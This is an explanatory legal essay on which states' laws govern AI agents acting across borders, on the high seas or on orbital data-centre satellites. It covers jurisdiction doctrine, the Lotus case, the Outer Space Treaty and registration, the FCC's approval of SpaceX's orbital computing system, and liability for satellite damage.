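# Which rules govern AI agents acting outside any single legal jurisdiction

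## What does it mean for an AI agent to act outside any single jurisdiction?

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions through tools, software or machines with little step-by-step human instruction. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) uses a similar definition and stresses that agents pursue complex goals under limited human oversight. An agent can buy a plane ticket, for example, rather than only answer questions about flights as a chatbot does. Agents also write and run code, send messages and operate equipment. *Governing AI Agents Globally*, a Just Security article by Partnership on AI staff, points out that many agents work online, so the harm they do crosses borders easily.

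Jurisdiction is a state's lawful power to make and apply rules, and it rests mostly on territory. An AI agent can fall outside any single jurisdiction if its hardware is in orbit or on the high seas, where no state has territory. The high seas are the waters beyond every state's territorial sea and exclusive economic zone (the belt, up to 200 nautical miles from the coast, where the coastal state controls resources). The same can happen when every machine and person involved is in some state's territory, but they are spread across several states and the event does not take place entirely within any one of them.

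### Whom the law addresses

An AI agent has no nationality and is not a legal person. It cannot own property, answer a lawsuit or go to prison. A statute about agents therefore has to put its duties on somebody else, usually the operator (the person or company that deploys the agent and can direct, change or stop it) or the developer (the company that built the model the agent runs on). It may also put duties on the user who gives the agent a task. Authorities can also act against property, for example by seizing a server or detaining a ship.

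Law has always dealt with technology by giving rights and duties to humans, including humans who act through what von der Dunk calls legal fictions, such as states and companies, according to his *Technology and the Unique Challenges of Applying Law* (2025). He thinks AI may disrupt this approach as it becomes doubtful whether a human made the decision at all. American law has so far kept this approach. According to Baker McKenzie's *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026), the humans and entities behind an agent are generally accountable, and a California statute stops defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Some scholars propose legal personhood for agents, which would let the law give rights and duties to agents as well as humans.

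### The powers to prescribe, adjudicate and enforce

International lawyers divide jurisdiction into three powers because different limits apply to each. Ryngaert (2021), in *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction*, takes his definitions from the Restatement (Fourth) of the Foreign Relations Law of the United States, the American Law Institute's influential statement of that law. A state prescribes when it makes law for persons, property or conduct. It adjudicates when it applies law to them, mainly through its courts, and it enforces when it compels compliance.

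A French case about online auctions shows the difference between the powers to prescribe, adjudicate and enforce. French law restricts the display of Nazi objects, which is an exercise of the power to prescribe. In November 2000 a Paris court ordered the American company Yahoo! to take steps against the sale of Nazi merchandise on its auction service, which is adjudication. Oxman (2007) notes in *Jurisdiction of States* that the servers were in the United States and that the service mainly addressed users there. To enforce the order, French officers could seize Yahoo! assets in France, but they had no authority to enter the company's offices in California.

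The power to adjudicate has the loosest limits of the three. Dodge, Roberts and Stephan (2018), in *Jurisdiction to Adjudicate Under Customary International Law*, argue that custom does not restrict a court's power over a defendant, apart from immunities such as those of foreign states. French courts will hear a case because the plaintiff is French, and American courts will hear one because someone served the defendant with papers during a short visit. Other states consider these practices excessive and decline to recognise the resulting judgments, but they do not protest that the practices break international law. Ryngaert, however, holds that custom at least potentially limits adjudication as well.

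In practice the powers overlap. Oxman observes that merely passing a statute can draw a diplomatic protest, because it implies a threat of enforcement. A court can also apply another country's law, and police can arrest a suspect for extradition over conduct their own state has no power to regulate.

### Grounds for claiming power

Oxman sets out the grounds on which states claim the power to prescribe law. A state needs only one of them, and several states can each have one for the same event.

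States most often base jurisdiction on territory. A state has jurisdiction over persons, property and activities within its borders, and not every element of an offence has to occur there. Oxman describes a fraudster in one country who persuades residents of another to send their money to a third. Both the state where the fraud began and the state where the fraudster carried it out may claim territorial jurisdiction. The same analysis applies if an AI agent emails the residents in the fraudster's place.

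A state may also regulate its nationals, including companies, wherever they are. An operator can have more than one home state because states use different tests for a company's nationality. Many common-law countries look to the place of incorporation, and many civil-law countries look to the company's seat. For some purposes, a state will also treat a company as its own because the state's residents control it.

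Under the effects doctrine, a state applies its law to conduct abroad that causes injury at home. The doctrine is easiest to apply to physical injury. Most of the controversy concerns economic harm, and speech and information raise the same difficulty, because one act can have effects in dozens of countries. Agents that trade, publish or negotiate online mostly produce these disputed kinds of effects.

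The protective principle covers attacks on the state's functions. Counterfeiting its currency is the standard example, and Oxman thinks the principle could extend to espionage or sabotage over the internet. Universal jurisdiction allows any state to try certain crimes that international law itself defines. It began with piracy and may now cover slavery, genocide, torture and war crimes. An agent's ordinary frauds and accidents are not on that list. Passive personality, a more contested ground, bases jurisdiction on the victim's nationality.

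### The Lotus judgment

On 2 August 1926, the French mail steamer Lotus collided with the Turkish collier Boz-Kourt on the high seas. The Boz-Kourt sank, and eight Turkish nationals died. When the Lotus reached Constantinople, Turkish authorities arrested Lieutenant Demons, the French officer who had been on watch, and the captain of the Turkish ship. A criminal court sentenced Demons to eighty days in prison and a fine of twenty-two pounds. France protested, and the two governments agreed to take the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice. The Permanent Court gave judgment in September 1927.

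France argued that Turkey had to point to a rule permitting the prosecution. Turkey replied that it could prosecute unless a rule prohibited it. The judges split evenly, and the president's casting vote decided the case for Turkey.

The judgment strictly limits enforcement. A state may not exercise its power in any form in another state's territory unless custom or a treaty allows it. Foreign ships on the high seas have the same protection. The court said that a warship present at a collision would break international law if it sent an officer aboard the foreign vessel to take evidence. Turkey could arrest Demons because he had come to Constantinople.

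On prescription, the court held that international law leaves states "a wide measure of discretion" to apply their laws and courts to persons, property and acts abroad, subject only to specific prohibitions. It found none that applied here. The negligence originated on the Lotus, but its effects occurred on the Boz-Kourt, which the court treated as equivalent to Turkish territory. France and Turkey could each prosecute the incident as a whole.

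The rule on enforcement still stands, and Dodge and colleagues, who drafted the Restatement's sections on jurisdiction, describe it as strictly territorial. The generous rule on prescription has lost support. Dodge and colleagues say that state practice has moved away from the Lotus and now requires a "genuine connection" between the state and what it regulates. Oxman leaves the theoretical point open but also says that a state must be able to identify a sufficient link. Csernus notes in *Might contain traces of Lotus* (2023) that three judges of the International Court of Justice wrote in 2002 that the 1927 position marked the "high water mark of laissez-faire".

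Treaty law has also reversed the outcome of the Lotus case. Article 97 of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea would bar a state in Turkey's position from prosecuting a foreign officer after a collision on the high seas. Csernus reads the article as an exception for collisions and other navigation incidents, and considers the Lotus judgment good law otherwise. He cites in support two decisions, from 2019 and 2020, that relied heavily on it.

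The 2019 decision by the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea nonetheless narrows what states may prescribe at sea. The Norstar, a Panamanian-flagged tanker, supplied fuel to luxury yachts on the high seas. At Italy's request, Spanish authorities arrested it in port on suspicion of tax fraud. Heidar (2026), the tribunal's president, explains in *The Law of the Sea and the International Regulation of Shipping* that a state can breach the freedom of navigation by extending its criminal and customs laws to lawful activities of foreign ships on the high seas, even if it enforces those laws only in port. The majority explicitly barred prescription as well as enforcement, in a passage quoted by Cot and other dissenting judges in *M/V "Norstar"*. The majority was narrow, and Csernus argues that some of the more controversial findings were unnecessary to the outcome, which would reduce their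 weight as precedent. If the ruling holds, a state cannot simply legislate against what software lawfully does aboard a foreign ship on the high seas.

Elsewhere, the genuine connection test restrains states less because nobody has defined it precisely. Ryngaert asks whether a dollar payment that merely clears through an American bank account connects a foreign transaction to the United States. A similar question could be asked about whether an agent is connected to a country when its instructions pass through a server there for a fraction of a second.

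### Five facts that tie an agent to a state

For an AI agent the possible connections come down to five facts:

- where the hardware is on which the agent runs
- who the operator is, and where
- who the developer is, and where
- who the user is, and where
- who suffers the harm, and where.

The state where the hardware is located can claim jurisdiction based on territory. The operator's and developer's home states can claim it based on nationality, and any state where their staff work can claim it based on territory. A user's home state can regulate what people do and buy within its borders. The state of the person harmed will normally base its claim on the effects within its territory.

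In an ordinary local accident, all of these point to one country, so nobody needs to ask which fact matters. Von der Dunk uses "unity of location" for the assumption that actor, act and victim are usually in the same legal space. That assumption fails under remote control, as it did in space activities long before AI. The table shows how these facts are typically spread across locations for three kinds of agent.

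| Fact | Agent on a satellite | Agent steering a ship | Agent working online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | In orbit, outside all territory | On board, on the high seas | In rented data centres in several countries |
| Operator | Company with a ground station in one state | Shipping company, perhaps with supervisors ashore in another state | Company that may have no office where the agent acts |
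| Developer | Firm that trained the model before launch | Supplier of navigation software | Firm that provides the model over the internet from its home state |
| User | Customer who buys images or computing | Charterer of the ship | Person or business that sets the task |
| Person harmed | Owner of another satellite, or somebody on the ground | Crew of another vessel, or people on a nearby coast | Anyone whom its messages, purchases or code reach |

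Von der Dunk considers the people on the ground the most useful target for regulating satellites. A state can regulate whoever sends commands from its territory, and through them what happens in orbit. This works well while someone is sending commands. As an AI agent makes more of the decisions on board, the ground operator's role shifts from sending individual commands to choosing to deploy the agent and being able to stop it. The state can still regulate the operator, but it becomes harder to say where the relevant act took place.

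Even the hardware can connect an online agent to two jurisdictions, since a foreign company may run the data centre. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) uses public information on 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States. American companies ran 18% of the projects, but these accounted for 48% of the investment value. Among projects with reported AI uses, the shares were 27% and 56%. These figures are rough because investment is a proxy for computing capacity, and the researchers could not identify an operator for 53% of all projects. They still show that when a government brings data centres onto its own soil, another government may have a claim based on the operator's nationality. Both the United States and China have laws that compel their companies to hand over data wherever the companies store it.

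*AI Agents Across the Atlantic*, a paper published by Stanford Law School, describes agents in Europe and the United States that depend on models, cloud services and data centres under foreign control. An agent can also call a new outside tool in the middle of a task, so the countries involved may change, and the operator may not know in advance which they will be.

### No territorial sovereign, and many claims

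Law still applies where no state has territorial sovereignty. The Lotus court reasoned that because no state has sovereignty over the high seas, each ship there stays under the authority of its flag State, the state whose nationality it holds through registration. Heidar likewise explains that ships are given a nationality to ensure that some state has authority over the vessel and conduct on board. In orbit, where the Outer Space Treaty forbids claims of sovereignty, a registered satellite remains under the jurisdiction of its State of registry. States also keep their power over operators on the ground.

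Overlapping jurisdiction is often the harder problem. The International Law Commission's *Extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2014) describes claims of jurisdiction over persons and acts abroad as once fairly exceptional but now increasingly common, partly because multinational companies have spread. Oxman finds overlapping claims harmless where states agree on the offence, as with piracy. Conflicts arise when one state prohibits what another permits or even requires. When the United States applied its antitrust and export rules to companies abroad, some governments responded with blocking statutes, which forbid their nationals to cooperate with the foreign law. An AI agent's operator could face the same conflict if one country's regulator demanded the agent's records and another country's law forbade their release.

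No general rule settles which claim prevails. Ryngaert looked for a customary duty on states to weigh each other's interests before they legislate and found too little state practice to support one. In 1988 the European Court of Justice refused to let such considerations limit European competition law, and in 1993 the US Supreme Court applied American antitrust law to London reinsurers whom British law already regulated. Ryngaert argues that broader principles, including non-intervention and proportionality, still call for some restraint. An operator can make that argument in court but still can't know beforehand whose rules to follow.

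A state can have a valid claim to jurisdiction and still be unable to enforce it. Richardson and colleagues distinguish a government's claim over a data centre from actual control of it, which depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing agreements between states. International law usually does not fill this gap directly. According to Just Security, it does not bind companies, and an agent's acts are not directly attributable to a state, so accountability depends heavily on domestic legal systems. In practice, the states that matter most are those where the operator keeps its staff, money or machines, whether or not anyone was harmed there.

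## Whose law applies to AI computing in orbit?

Several companies plan to put AI computers on satellites, where sunlight can power them almost continuously. On 25 November 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses the use of radio frequencies, approved a SpaceX system of up to one million such satellites. Since no state has territory in orbit, the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 instead requires one state to license and supervise the private operator and lets one state keep jurisdiction over the satellite. These are usually the same state, though the treaty does not require it.

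### What the Outer Space Treaty requires

Article II of the Outer Space Treaty prohibits "national appropriation" of outer space by claim of sovereignty, use, occupation or any other means. A state therefore cannot justify applying its law to a satellite by claiming that the satellite is in its part of space. Under Article III, international law applies to activities in outer space.

Under Article VI, private activity in space requires "authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party". Authorisation usually means a licence before launch. Supervision lasts as long as the activity does, so a government that issues a licence and then loses interest has met only part of its duty. (Article VI also makes states internationally responsible for private space activities, which is a separate issue.)

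The treaty does not define the "appropriate" state. National space laws commonly cover the state's own companies and anyone who launches from its territory, so several states can qualify. Suppose an American company launches a computing satellite from New Zealand and rents processors on it to a French firm, which uses them to run an AI agent. The United States and New Zealand both have a good case for being an appropriate state. France's position depends on whether its firm is carrying on an activity in outer space or merely using a cloud service whose machines are in orbit. The drafters had no reason to consider this question in 1967, and the text supports either answer.

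Under Article VIII, the state that has registered a satellite or other space object "shall retain jurisdiction and control over such object", and over any personnel, while it is in space. "Personnel" refers to people, so it doesn't include an AI agent. But authority over a computer would have little effect without authority over the programs running on it, so the natural reading is that the state of registry may also make rules for the agent. An operator might object that an agent uploaded years after launch is not part of the object launched. This shouldn't matter much in practice, because the state can regulate how the operator uses the processor, whatever the legal status of the software.

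Article VIII gives a state the power to make laws for satellites on its register, but it does not extend the state's existing laws to them. For example, a privacy statute that applies only within the state's borders does not cover a satellite merely because the satellite is on that state's register. The legislature has to extend the statute, or a court has to interpret it as already applying in orbit.

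### Choosing a register and selling a satellite in orbit

Under the Registration Convention, which opened for signature in 1975, only a launching State may register a space object. A launching State is one that launches the object, procures its launch, or provides the territory or facility for the launch. If there are several launching States, they must agree on which of them will register the object, and they may make a separate agreement about jurisdiction and control. In the New Zealand example, the two governments could put the satellite on either country's register, but not on both.

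A satellite operator therefore has less freedom than a shipowner choosing a flag, because it cannot simply pay a state with no part in the launch to register its satellite. It can still influence which state registers the satellite by choosing where to incorporate and where to launch. States disagree on whether a private company's home state "procures" a launch when the company buys one.

The register contains little about the activity on board. The state has to give the United Nations the names of the launching states, a designator, the date and place of launch, the basic orbit and the object's "general function". It does not have to name the operator or the software. If a person harmed by an agent in orbit knew which satellite was involved, they could identify the responsible government from the register, but perhaps not the company.

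A sale in orbit can leave a satellite with a State of registry that is not the operator's home state. Launching States can transfer registration between themselves fairly easily. When Hong Kong returned to China in 1997, China took over the United Kingdom's registration of several satellites belonging to Hong Kong companies, which it could do because Chinese rockets had launched them. But if the buyer's home state had no part in the launch, it cannot become the State of registry under the Convention.

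The Netherlands faced this problem after the Dutch company New Skies acquired satellites already in orbit. In a 2003 letter, the Dutch government told the United Nations that it was not a launching State for the satellites, but that it accepted responsibility for them under Article VI and asserted jurisdiction and control under Article VIII. The letter is evidence that some states base jurisdiction on who operates a satellite, even against the Convention's wording. In 2007 the UN General Assembly recommended that states report a change of operator in orbit, but the recommendation is not binding.

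After such a sale, the seller's state might keep legal jurisdiction as the State of registry, while the buyer's engineers in another country decided which AI agents to install. The state where the engineers work could order them to shut an agent down. The State of registry would have to ask that state for help, unless the two governments had already made an agreement.

### Does the law change as a satellite passes overhead?

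Some commentary suggests that a satellite enters a new jurisdiction each time it passes over a national border. Joseph Yaffe, chief legal officer of Aetherflux, which plans orbital data centres, raises this worry in Bloomberg Law's *‘Digital Flag State’ Rule Would Give Space Law a Regulatory Boost* (2026). In his example, an American bank sends its fraud-detection model to a satellite, which twenty minutes later passes over a country with strict data laws or one under US sanctions. Yaffe answers "maybe" to the question of whether the bank has exported its data to that country.

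Article II of the Outer Space Treaty prevents a country from claiming the orbits above it, and jurisdiction under Article VIII does not change with a satellite's position. Under the Chicago Convention on civil aviation, however, states have complete sovereignty over their airspace. They have never agreed on the altitude at which airspace ends, but the usual proposals are around 100 kilometres, and SpaceX's computing satellites will fly at 500 kilometres or more.

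State practice also suggests that a country's sovereignty does not extend into orbit. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, governments did not protest that it passed over their territory without permission. In the 1976 Bogotá Declaration, a group of equatorial states claimed the parts of the geostationary orbit above them, but other states did not accept the claim. Even photographing a country from orbit does not require its consent. The remote sensing principles that the UN General Assembly adopted in 1986 give photographed states access to the data on reasonable terms, but no right to veto the photography.

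A state can regulate the use of a satellite service on its own soil. Iran complained to the International Telecommunication Union that SpaceX's Starlink internet service was operating in Iran without permission. The union's Radio Regulations Board agreed that transmissions from Iranian territory needed Iran's authorisation. The board turned to Norway and the United States, the governments associated with the satellite network, because Iran could not switch the satellites off.

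Brazil had more leverage because Starlink had customers, money and a licence there, and that leverage did not depend on where the satellites were. In August 2024 a Supreme Court judge froze Starlink's Brazilian accounts in a dispute over fines on the social network X, which Elon Musk also controls. Starlink at first refused to block X for its Brazilian customers but gave in within days.

Suppose a hospital in Munich uses an AI agent on a US-registered satellite to sort patient records, and the agent sends some of them to the wrong people while the satellite is over Brazil. The United States may regulate the satellite and its American operator. Germany and the European Union may regulate the hospital and its handling of the records. Brazil has no claim unless a recipient, a victim or the operator's business connects the event to Brazil.

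### The Starmind approval

On 30 January 2026, SpaceX applied to the FCC for a system of orbital data centres, which it calls Starmind. It said the system would provide AI computing to consumers, companies and governments around the world. According to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026), the company wanted orbits between 500 and 2,000 kilometres and an exemption from the rules that ordinarily require half of a system to be deployed within six years and the rest within nine.

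The FCC imposed deadlines, but much longer ones, which Smith (2026), in *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*, sets out:

- one satellite by 25 November 2033
- 10% of the total by 25 November 2035
- 50% by 25 November 2038
- the remainder by 25 November 2040.

The satellites will communicate mainly by laser. According to CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation*, SpaceX may use two radio bands only for backup and emergency commands, tracking and status data. It cannot claim protection from other operators' interference, and it must stop any transmission that causes documented harmful interference until it fixes the problem. The FCC capped altitudes at 1,002 kilometres, about half of what SpaceX requested. The licence runs for 15 years from when SpaceX certifies that its first satellite works. The FCC put off deciding whether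 SpaceX may dispose of some satellites by means other than burning them up in the atmosphere.

SpaceX must also file reports every January and July that include how many satellites it has deployed, how many communicated with Earth and how many it has taken out of operation, according to Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* (2026).

The American Astronomical Society, the satellite operator Viasat and Amazon's satellite business had asked the FCC to refuse SpaceX's plan. An Associated Press report, NPR's *FCC says SpaceX can deploy 1 million satellites for data centers* (2026), says that the FCC found the plan met its debris rules and served the public interest, and that it dismissed issues over which it had no authority. Smith reports that these issues included effects on the environment and on astronomy. A few weeks earlier, the FCC had voted to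 exempt satellite licensing from reviews under the main US environmental statute, according to SatNews' *FCC Votes to Exempt Satellite Licensing from NEPA Environmental Reviews* (2026). The astronomers replied that no other licensing agency can take their concerns into account, so nobody considers issues outside the FCC's powers.

The same difficulty arises with AI. The reported conditions cover radio, orbits, deployment and disposal, but not the models SpaceX will run, the customers who will rent the computers, or what those customers' agents may do.

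### Which US body supervises the AI on board?

No US agency has a statutory duty to supervise AI computing in orbit as such. The Office of Space Commerce's *Department of Commerce Proposal Responding to Executive Order 14335 Section 5* (2026) lists orbital computing among the new activities that "fall outside of the existing legislative authorities". Congress has divided space regulation by subject, as the table shows.

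| US body | What it reviews | Bearing on AI in orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Aviation Administration | Launch and re-entry, including the payload | A check before launch, for safety, security and foreign policy |
| FCC | Radio use and space debris | Conditions on the satellite's communications and disposal |
| Office of Space Commerce, remote-sensing licences | Private satellites that observe the Earth | Only if the satellite also collects images or similar data |
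| Office of Space Commerce, new certification | New activities, including orbital computing | Whatever the operator commits to, if it chooses to apply |

The gap dates back at least to the Obama administration. *Department of Commerce Takes Step Towards Mission Authorization* (2026) recounts how that administration wanted the Department of Transportation to oversee new space activities, while Republicans in Congress preferred the Department of Commerce. A bill to give Commerce the task nearly passed in 2018. The Biden administration sent Congress its own proposal in 2023, just as a House committee was about to take up a very different bill, and both stalled. President Trump's administration has gone ahead without new legislation.

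The March 2026 proposal would create a voluntary certificate. A company would describe its mission and commit to a set of requirements, and other agencies would then look for problems. The Department of Commerce would have to grant the certificate within 120 days, or 180 if agencies disagree, unless it finds that the applicant is unlikely to keep its commitments or that the mission threatens national security, safety, or US international obligations and foreign relations. Later supervision would rely mainly on periodic statements by the operator and limited reports, with closer review after a warning sign or a material change.

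Material changes include changes to the "operational concept" and to "safety-critical systems", so an operator would probably have to report handing collision avoidance to a new AI agent. It is much less clear that the operator would have to report a customer's agent that trades shares or writes code on the same satellite. The proposal is designed for supervising the satellite, and such an agent can do a great deal of damage on Earth without moving the satellite.

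Lawyers in the National Law Review expect the certificate to fill a significant gap in how the United States meets its treaty obligations. Because operators may decline to take part, it can fill that gap only partly. The scheme is still in a pilot phase, which Greenberg Traurig's *Office of Space Commerce Launches Mission Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) describes as non-binding. According to the Office of Space Commerce's *Space Commerce Certification*, the office chose four companies for the pilot in November 2026 and published a draft application form for comment. Other agencies keep their own powers, so a certificate does not replace an FCC licence.

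Whether this leaves the United States in breach of Article VI depends on how much supervision the article requires. The duty covers activities in outer space and their conformity with the treaty. On a narrow reading, a government meets it by checking for collisions, debris, weapons and interference, and need not check whether a program on board gives users on the ground bad medical advice. On a broader reading, computing is the satellite's whole activity, so the government must supervise the computing too. The narrow reading fits the practice of most licensing systems, but it becomes harder to defend once an agent on board can issue commands to satellites, including those of other operators.

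In the meantime, ordinary American law on fraud, computer crime and contracts still binds SpaceX, but no agency examines orbital AI before something goes wrong.

The European Commission's proposed EU Space Act covers collision risk, debris, cybersecurity, environmental footprint and light pollution, but it does not set rules for the decisions of AI agents on board spacecraft. It would reach some of the effects that the FCC declined to consider. The Commission published the proposal in June 2025, and it would apply from 1 January 2030 if the European Parliament and the Council both adopt it. Non-EU operators offering space services or data in the EU would have to register and comply, unless the Commission accepted their home country's rules as equivalent. The US government has objected to the burden on American companies.

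### How states have extended their law to spacecraft

The United States has used the power that Article VIII confers to extend its patent law to orbit. A US patent normally applies only within the United States, so a company might have argued that it could use a patented invention in orbit without a licence. In 1990 Congress closed most of this gap with section 105 of the Patent Act, which treats an invention made, used or sold on a space object under US jurisdiction or control as made, used or sold within the United States.

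Under the section, US patent law covers objects on a foreign register only if the United States and the State of registry have specifically agreed to it. The register could therefore decide a lawsuit over orbital AI. If an operator runs a patented training method entirely on a US-registered satellite, the patent owner can treat this as use in the United States. If the same satellite is on Luxembourg's register, the owner would need either such an agreement or an infringing act on the ground.

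Congress has also extended parts of federal criminal law to space vehicles on the US register, but the wording fits crewed flight better than data centres. A vehicle is "in flight" from when its external doors close after people board until a door opens for them to leave. No one boards or leaves an uncrewed satellite, so a prosecutor would do better to rely on the ordinary reach of computer-crime law.

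The International Space Station shows how several legal systems can operate on one connected structure. Under the 1998 agreement between the United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and eleven European governments, each partner registers the modules it provides and keeps jurisdiction over them and over its own nationals anywhere on the station. An American astronaut remains under American jurisdiction while inside the Japanese laboratory, which is under Japanese jurisdiction.

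The agreement has different rules for intellectual property and criminal law. For patents and other intellectual property, the applicable law depends on the module where the activity takes place, so an invention made in the Japanese laboratory counts as made in Japan. The European Space Agency registers the European module, and any European partner state may treat activity there as having occurred in its territory. In criminal cases, the suspect's state of nationality has jurisdiction first. If the victim is from another partner state, or another partner's module is damaged, the two states must consult. The affected state may prosecute if the suspect's state agrees or gives no assurance that it will prosecute.

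The rule for modules fits an AI agent, but the rule for people does not, because an agent has no nationality. Governments could still follow the station's partners in choosing which country's law applies subject by subject. The state that registered a shared orbital data centre might decide patent questions, while the operator's home state handled misconduct by the operator's agents. The station's partners could negotiate such terms because they were few and were building the station together. Starmind's customers will be all over the world, and their governments have not agreed to anything comparable.

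### The proposal for a digital flag state

Yaffe's remedy for the bank's uncertainty is to treat a satellite's data as the sea treats a ship. Regulators would interpret Article VIII to cover the "digital payload" as well as the hardware. His "digital flag state" has three parts:

- For privacy and export control, a US-licensed satellite would count as American soil, provided that hardware security keeps foreign actors out.
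- Other countries' data laws would apply only at the ground stations where data leaves or returns to Earth.
- Passing overhead would not trigger any country's data laws.

To qualify, an operator would have to prove by cryptographic means that nobody had tampered with the hardware and that it was physically isolated.

The last of the three parts is already the law, as explained above. The United States could enact the first by doing for privacy and export control what it did for patents. The provision would have to mean "treat as if it were American soil", because a literal claim to territory would be hard to reconcile with Article II. American export regulations already do much of this. Under them, launching a payload into space is not in itself an export. They also exclude unclassified technical data that the sender protects with strong end-to-end encryption, subject to conditions on where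 it is stored.

Yaffe also wants data in orbit to be subject only to the law of the satellite's flag state, which is the difficult part. The law of the sea gives a flag state "exclusive" jurisdiction on the high seas, with exceptions, but Article VIII doesn't use that word. It lets the state of registry keep its jurisdiction and leaves other states free to regulate their own companies and residents. The United States can extend its own law to a satellite, but it can't cancel Germany's law for a German hospital whose records are on board. Exempting the data from other countries' laws would take a treaty, or at least a decision by each of their governments.

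Network design further complicates compliance. Starmind's lasers will pass data between satellites and through the Starlink network to ground stations, according to the FCC. If the network's software chooses the route, the country where data comes down may change from one moment to the next, and the operator's compliance problem shifts from the satellites to the ground stations. The operator could fix this by restricting the routes for sensitive data, though that would somewhat reduce speed and capacity.

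The proposal also suits stored data better than it suits agents. A bank's encrypted file can stay on a satellite without affecting anyone on the ground. An agent is useful because it sends messages, places orders and changes records on the ground, and each of these acts takes it outside the protected space. Cryptographic proof that the hardware is intact does not establish that the agent behaved lawfully. A digital flag would settle only which country's storage and export rules apply while the data is on the satellite, which has some value to a bank's compliance department.

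### Does EU data protection law follow an EU-registered satellite?

Article 3(3) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) might already work like a digital flag. The GDPR mainly covers personal data handled by companies that are established in the Union or deal with people there. Article 3(3) extends it to data handled by a controller (whoever decides why and how to process the data) that is outside the Union but "in a place where Member State law applies by virtue of public international law". The regulation's recitals give embassies and consulates as examples.

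The argument that EU data protection law applies to satellites relies on an analogy with ships. In guidelines adopted in 2019, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, considered a German-registered cruise ship that processes its guests' data in international waters. The board concluded that Article 3(3) of the GDPR applies because of the ship's registration. Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty gives a State of registry jurisdiction over its satellites, much as the law of the sea does over ships. By that reasoning, a satellite on the French or Luxembourg register is also a place where a member state's law applies.

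The analogy is reasonable, but Article 3(3) refers to a controller "in a place". A cruise company has staff on its ship, whereas a computing satellite has nobody aboard and the company that controls the data is in an office on Earth. The provision also covers only controllers. A business that rents out computing power usually handles data on its customers' instructions, which makes it a processor, so Article 3(3) may not cover the satellite operator. Article VIII also only permits a member state to apply its law and does not itself make that law apply. A defender of the argument could answer that the GDPR supplies the rule, and that the cruise ship needed no special German statute either. Coverage is even more doubtful for satellites on the European Space Agency's register, because the agency is not an EU member state and several of its members are outside the Union.

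The argument changes the result in few cases. A European operator or customer normally falls under the GDPR through its establishment in the Union, wherever the satellite is registered. Article 3(3) would matter if, for example, a Kenyan insurer with only Kenyan customers rented processors on a Luxembourg-registered satellite. On the broad reading, European law would protect those customers because of the satellite's registration. That seems odd, although the board accepted much the same result for a cruise passenger of any nationality. Luxembourg's regulator would also struggle to collect a fine from an insurer with no assets in Europe. It could more easily collect one from the satellite's operator if the operator had its offices in Luxembourg.

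## Who pays when an autonomous satellite causes damage?

A government may have to pay for damage caused by a satellite, even if a private company owned the satellite and an AI agent was steering it. The *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (1972), usually called the Liability Convention, places liability on launching States, the same states that can register a satellite. *Autonomizing Outer Space* (Li, 2025), which examines how the Convention would apply to AI, reports that 100 states had ratified it by November 2024. A government's national law determines whether it can recover the money from the operator.

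### What the Liability Convention requires

The standard of liability depends on where the damage occurs. A launching State is "absolutely liable" for damage on the Earth's surface or to an aircraft in flight. The victim's government has to show that the space object caused the damage, but not that anybody made a mistake. The launching State can avoid some or all of the payment by proving that the claimant's side caused the damage intentionally or through gross negligence. It cannot use this defence if its own activity broke international law.

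If one satellite damages another in space, the launching State pays only if the damage was due to its own fault or "the fault of persons for whom it is responsible". The Convention does not define fault.

Several states can be liable for the same damage. Suppose the United States and New Zealand are both launching States of a satellite that falls on an Australian farm. Australia could claim the full sum from either of them, and whichever paid could ask the other for a contribution. New Zealand could be liable merely because the launch took place on its territory, even if it had never examined the software that brought the satellite down.

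If a satellite is sold in orbit, the original launching States still have to pay for damage it causes on the ground, even if the new owner has replaced all the software on board. The sale does not pass this liability to the buyer's home state.

The Convention does not cover damage to a launching State's own nationals. It also excludes damage to foreigners who are taking part in the operation or are near a planned launch or recovery area at that State's invitation.

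Only states can make claims under the Convention. The victim's state of nationality may claim first, then the state where the damage occurred, then the state where the victim permanently lives. If all of them decline, the victim gets nothing under it. A state must claim through diplomatic channels, normally within a year of the damage or of identifying the launching state. The victim doesn't have to sue in the launching state's courts first, but no state can bring a claim under the Convention while a lawsuit over the same damage is in progress there.

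If negotiations don't settle the claim within a year, either government can demand a three-member Claims Commission. Each government appoints one member, and they choose the chair together. The commission's decision is binding only if both governments have agreed to be bound. Otherwise it is a recommendation that they must consider in good faith. According to the Irish Treaty Series, Ireland promised when it ratified the Convention to treat such decisions as binding in disputes with any state that made the same promise.

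### How states have used the Convention

Li counts only one formal claim up to November 2024. It concerned Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor that broke up over Canada on 24 January 1978. Canada's statement of claim, which Japan's space agency published in *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981), describes debris in the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan. All but two of the recovered fragments were radioactive, some lethally.

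Canadian agencies spent almost C$14 million on the search and clean-up, but Canada claimed only C$6,041,174.70. Schwartz and Berlin (1982), in *After the Fall*, explain that the claim left out staff and equipment costs that Canada would have paid anyway. Canada also didn't ask for interest, although they think it would have been justified in asking. Canada argued that radioactive debris had made part of its territory unfit for use and that this was "damage to property".

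Talks began about a year after the claim. In April 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million, without expressly acknowledging liability. Von der Dunk (2009), in *Too-Close Encounters of the Third-Party Kind*, points out that the settlement did not mention the Convention. The settlement therefore did not decide whether clean-up costs count as damage.

Li considers the case a success because the two governments could negotiate the sum without investigating why the satellite had failed. That is fair, but the case was easy because the Soviet Union had owned, launched and operated the satellite and admitted that the debris was its own. If an AI agent steered a satellite into the ground, the claimant would not have to prove fault either.

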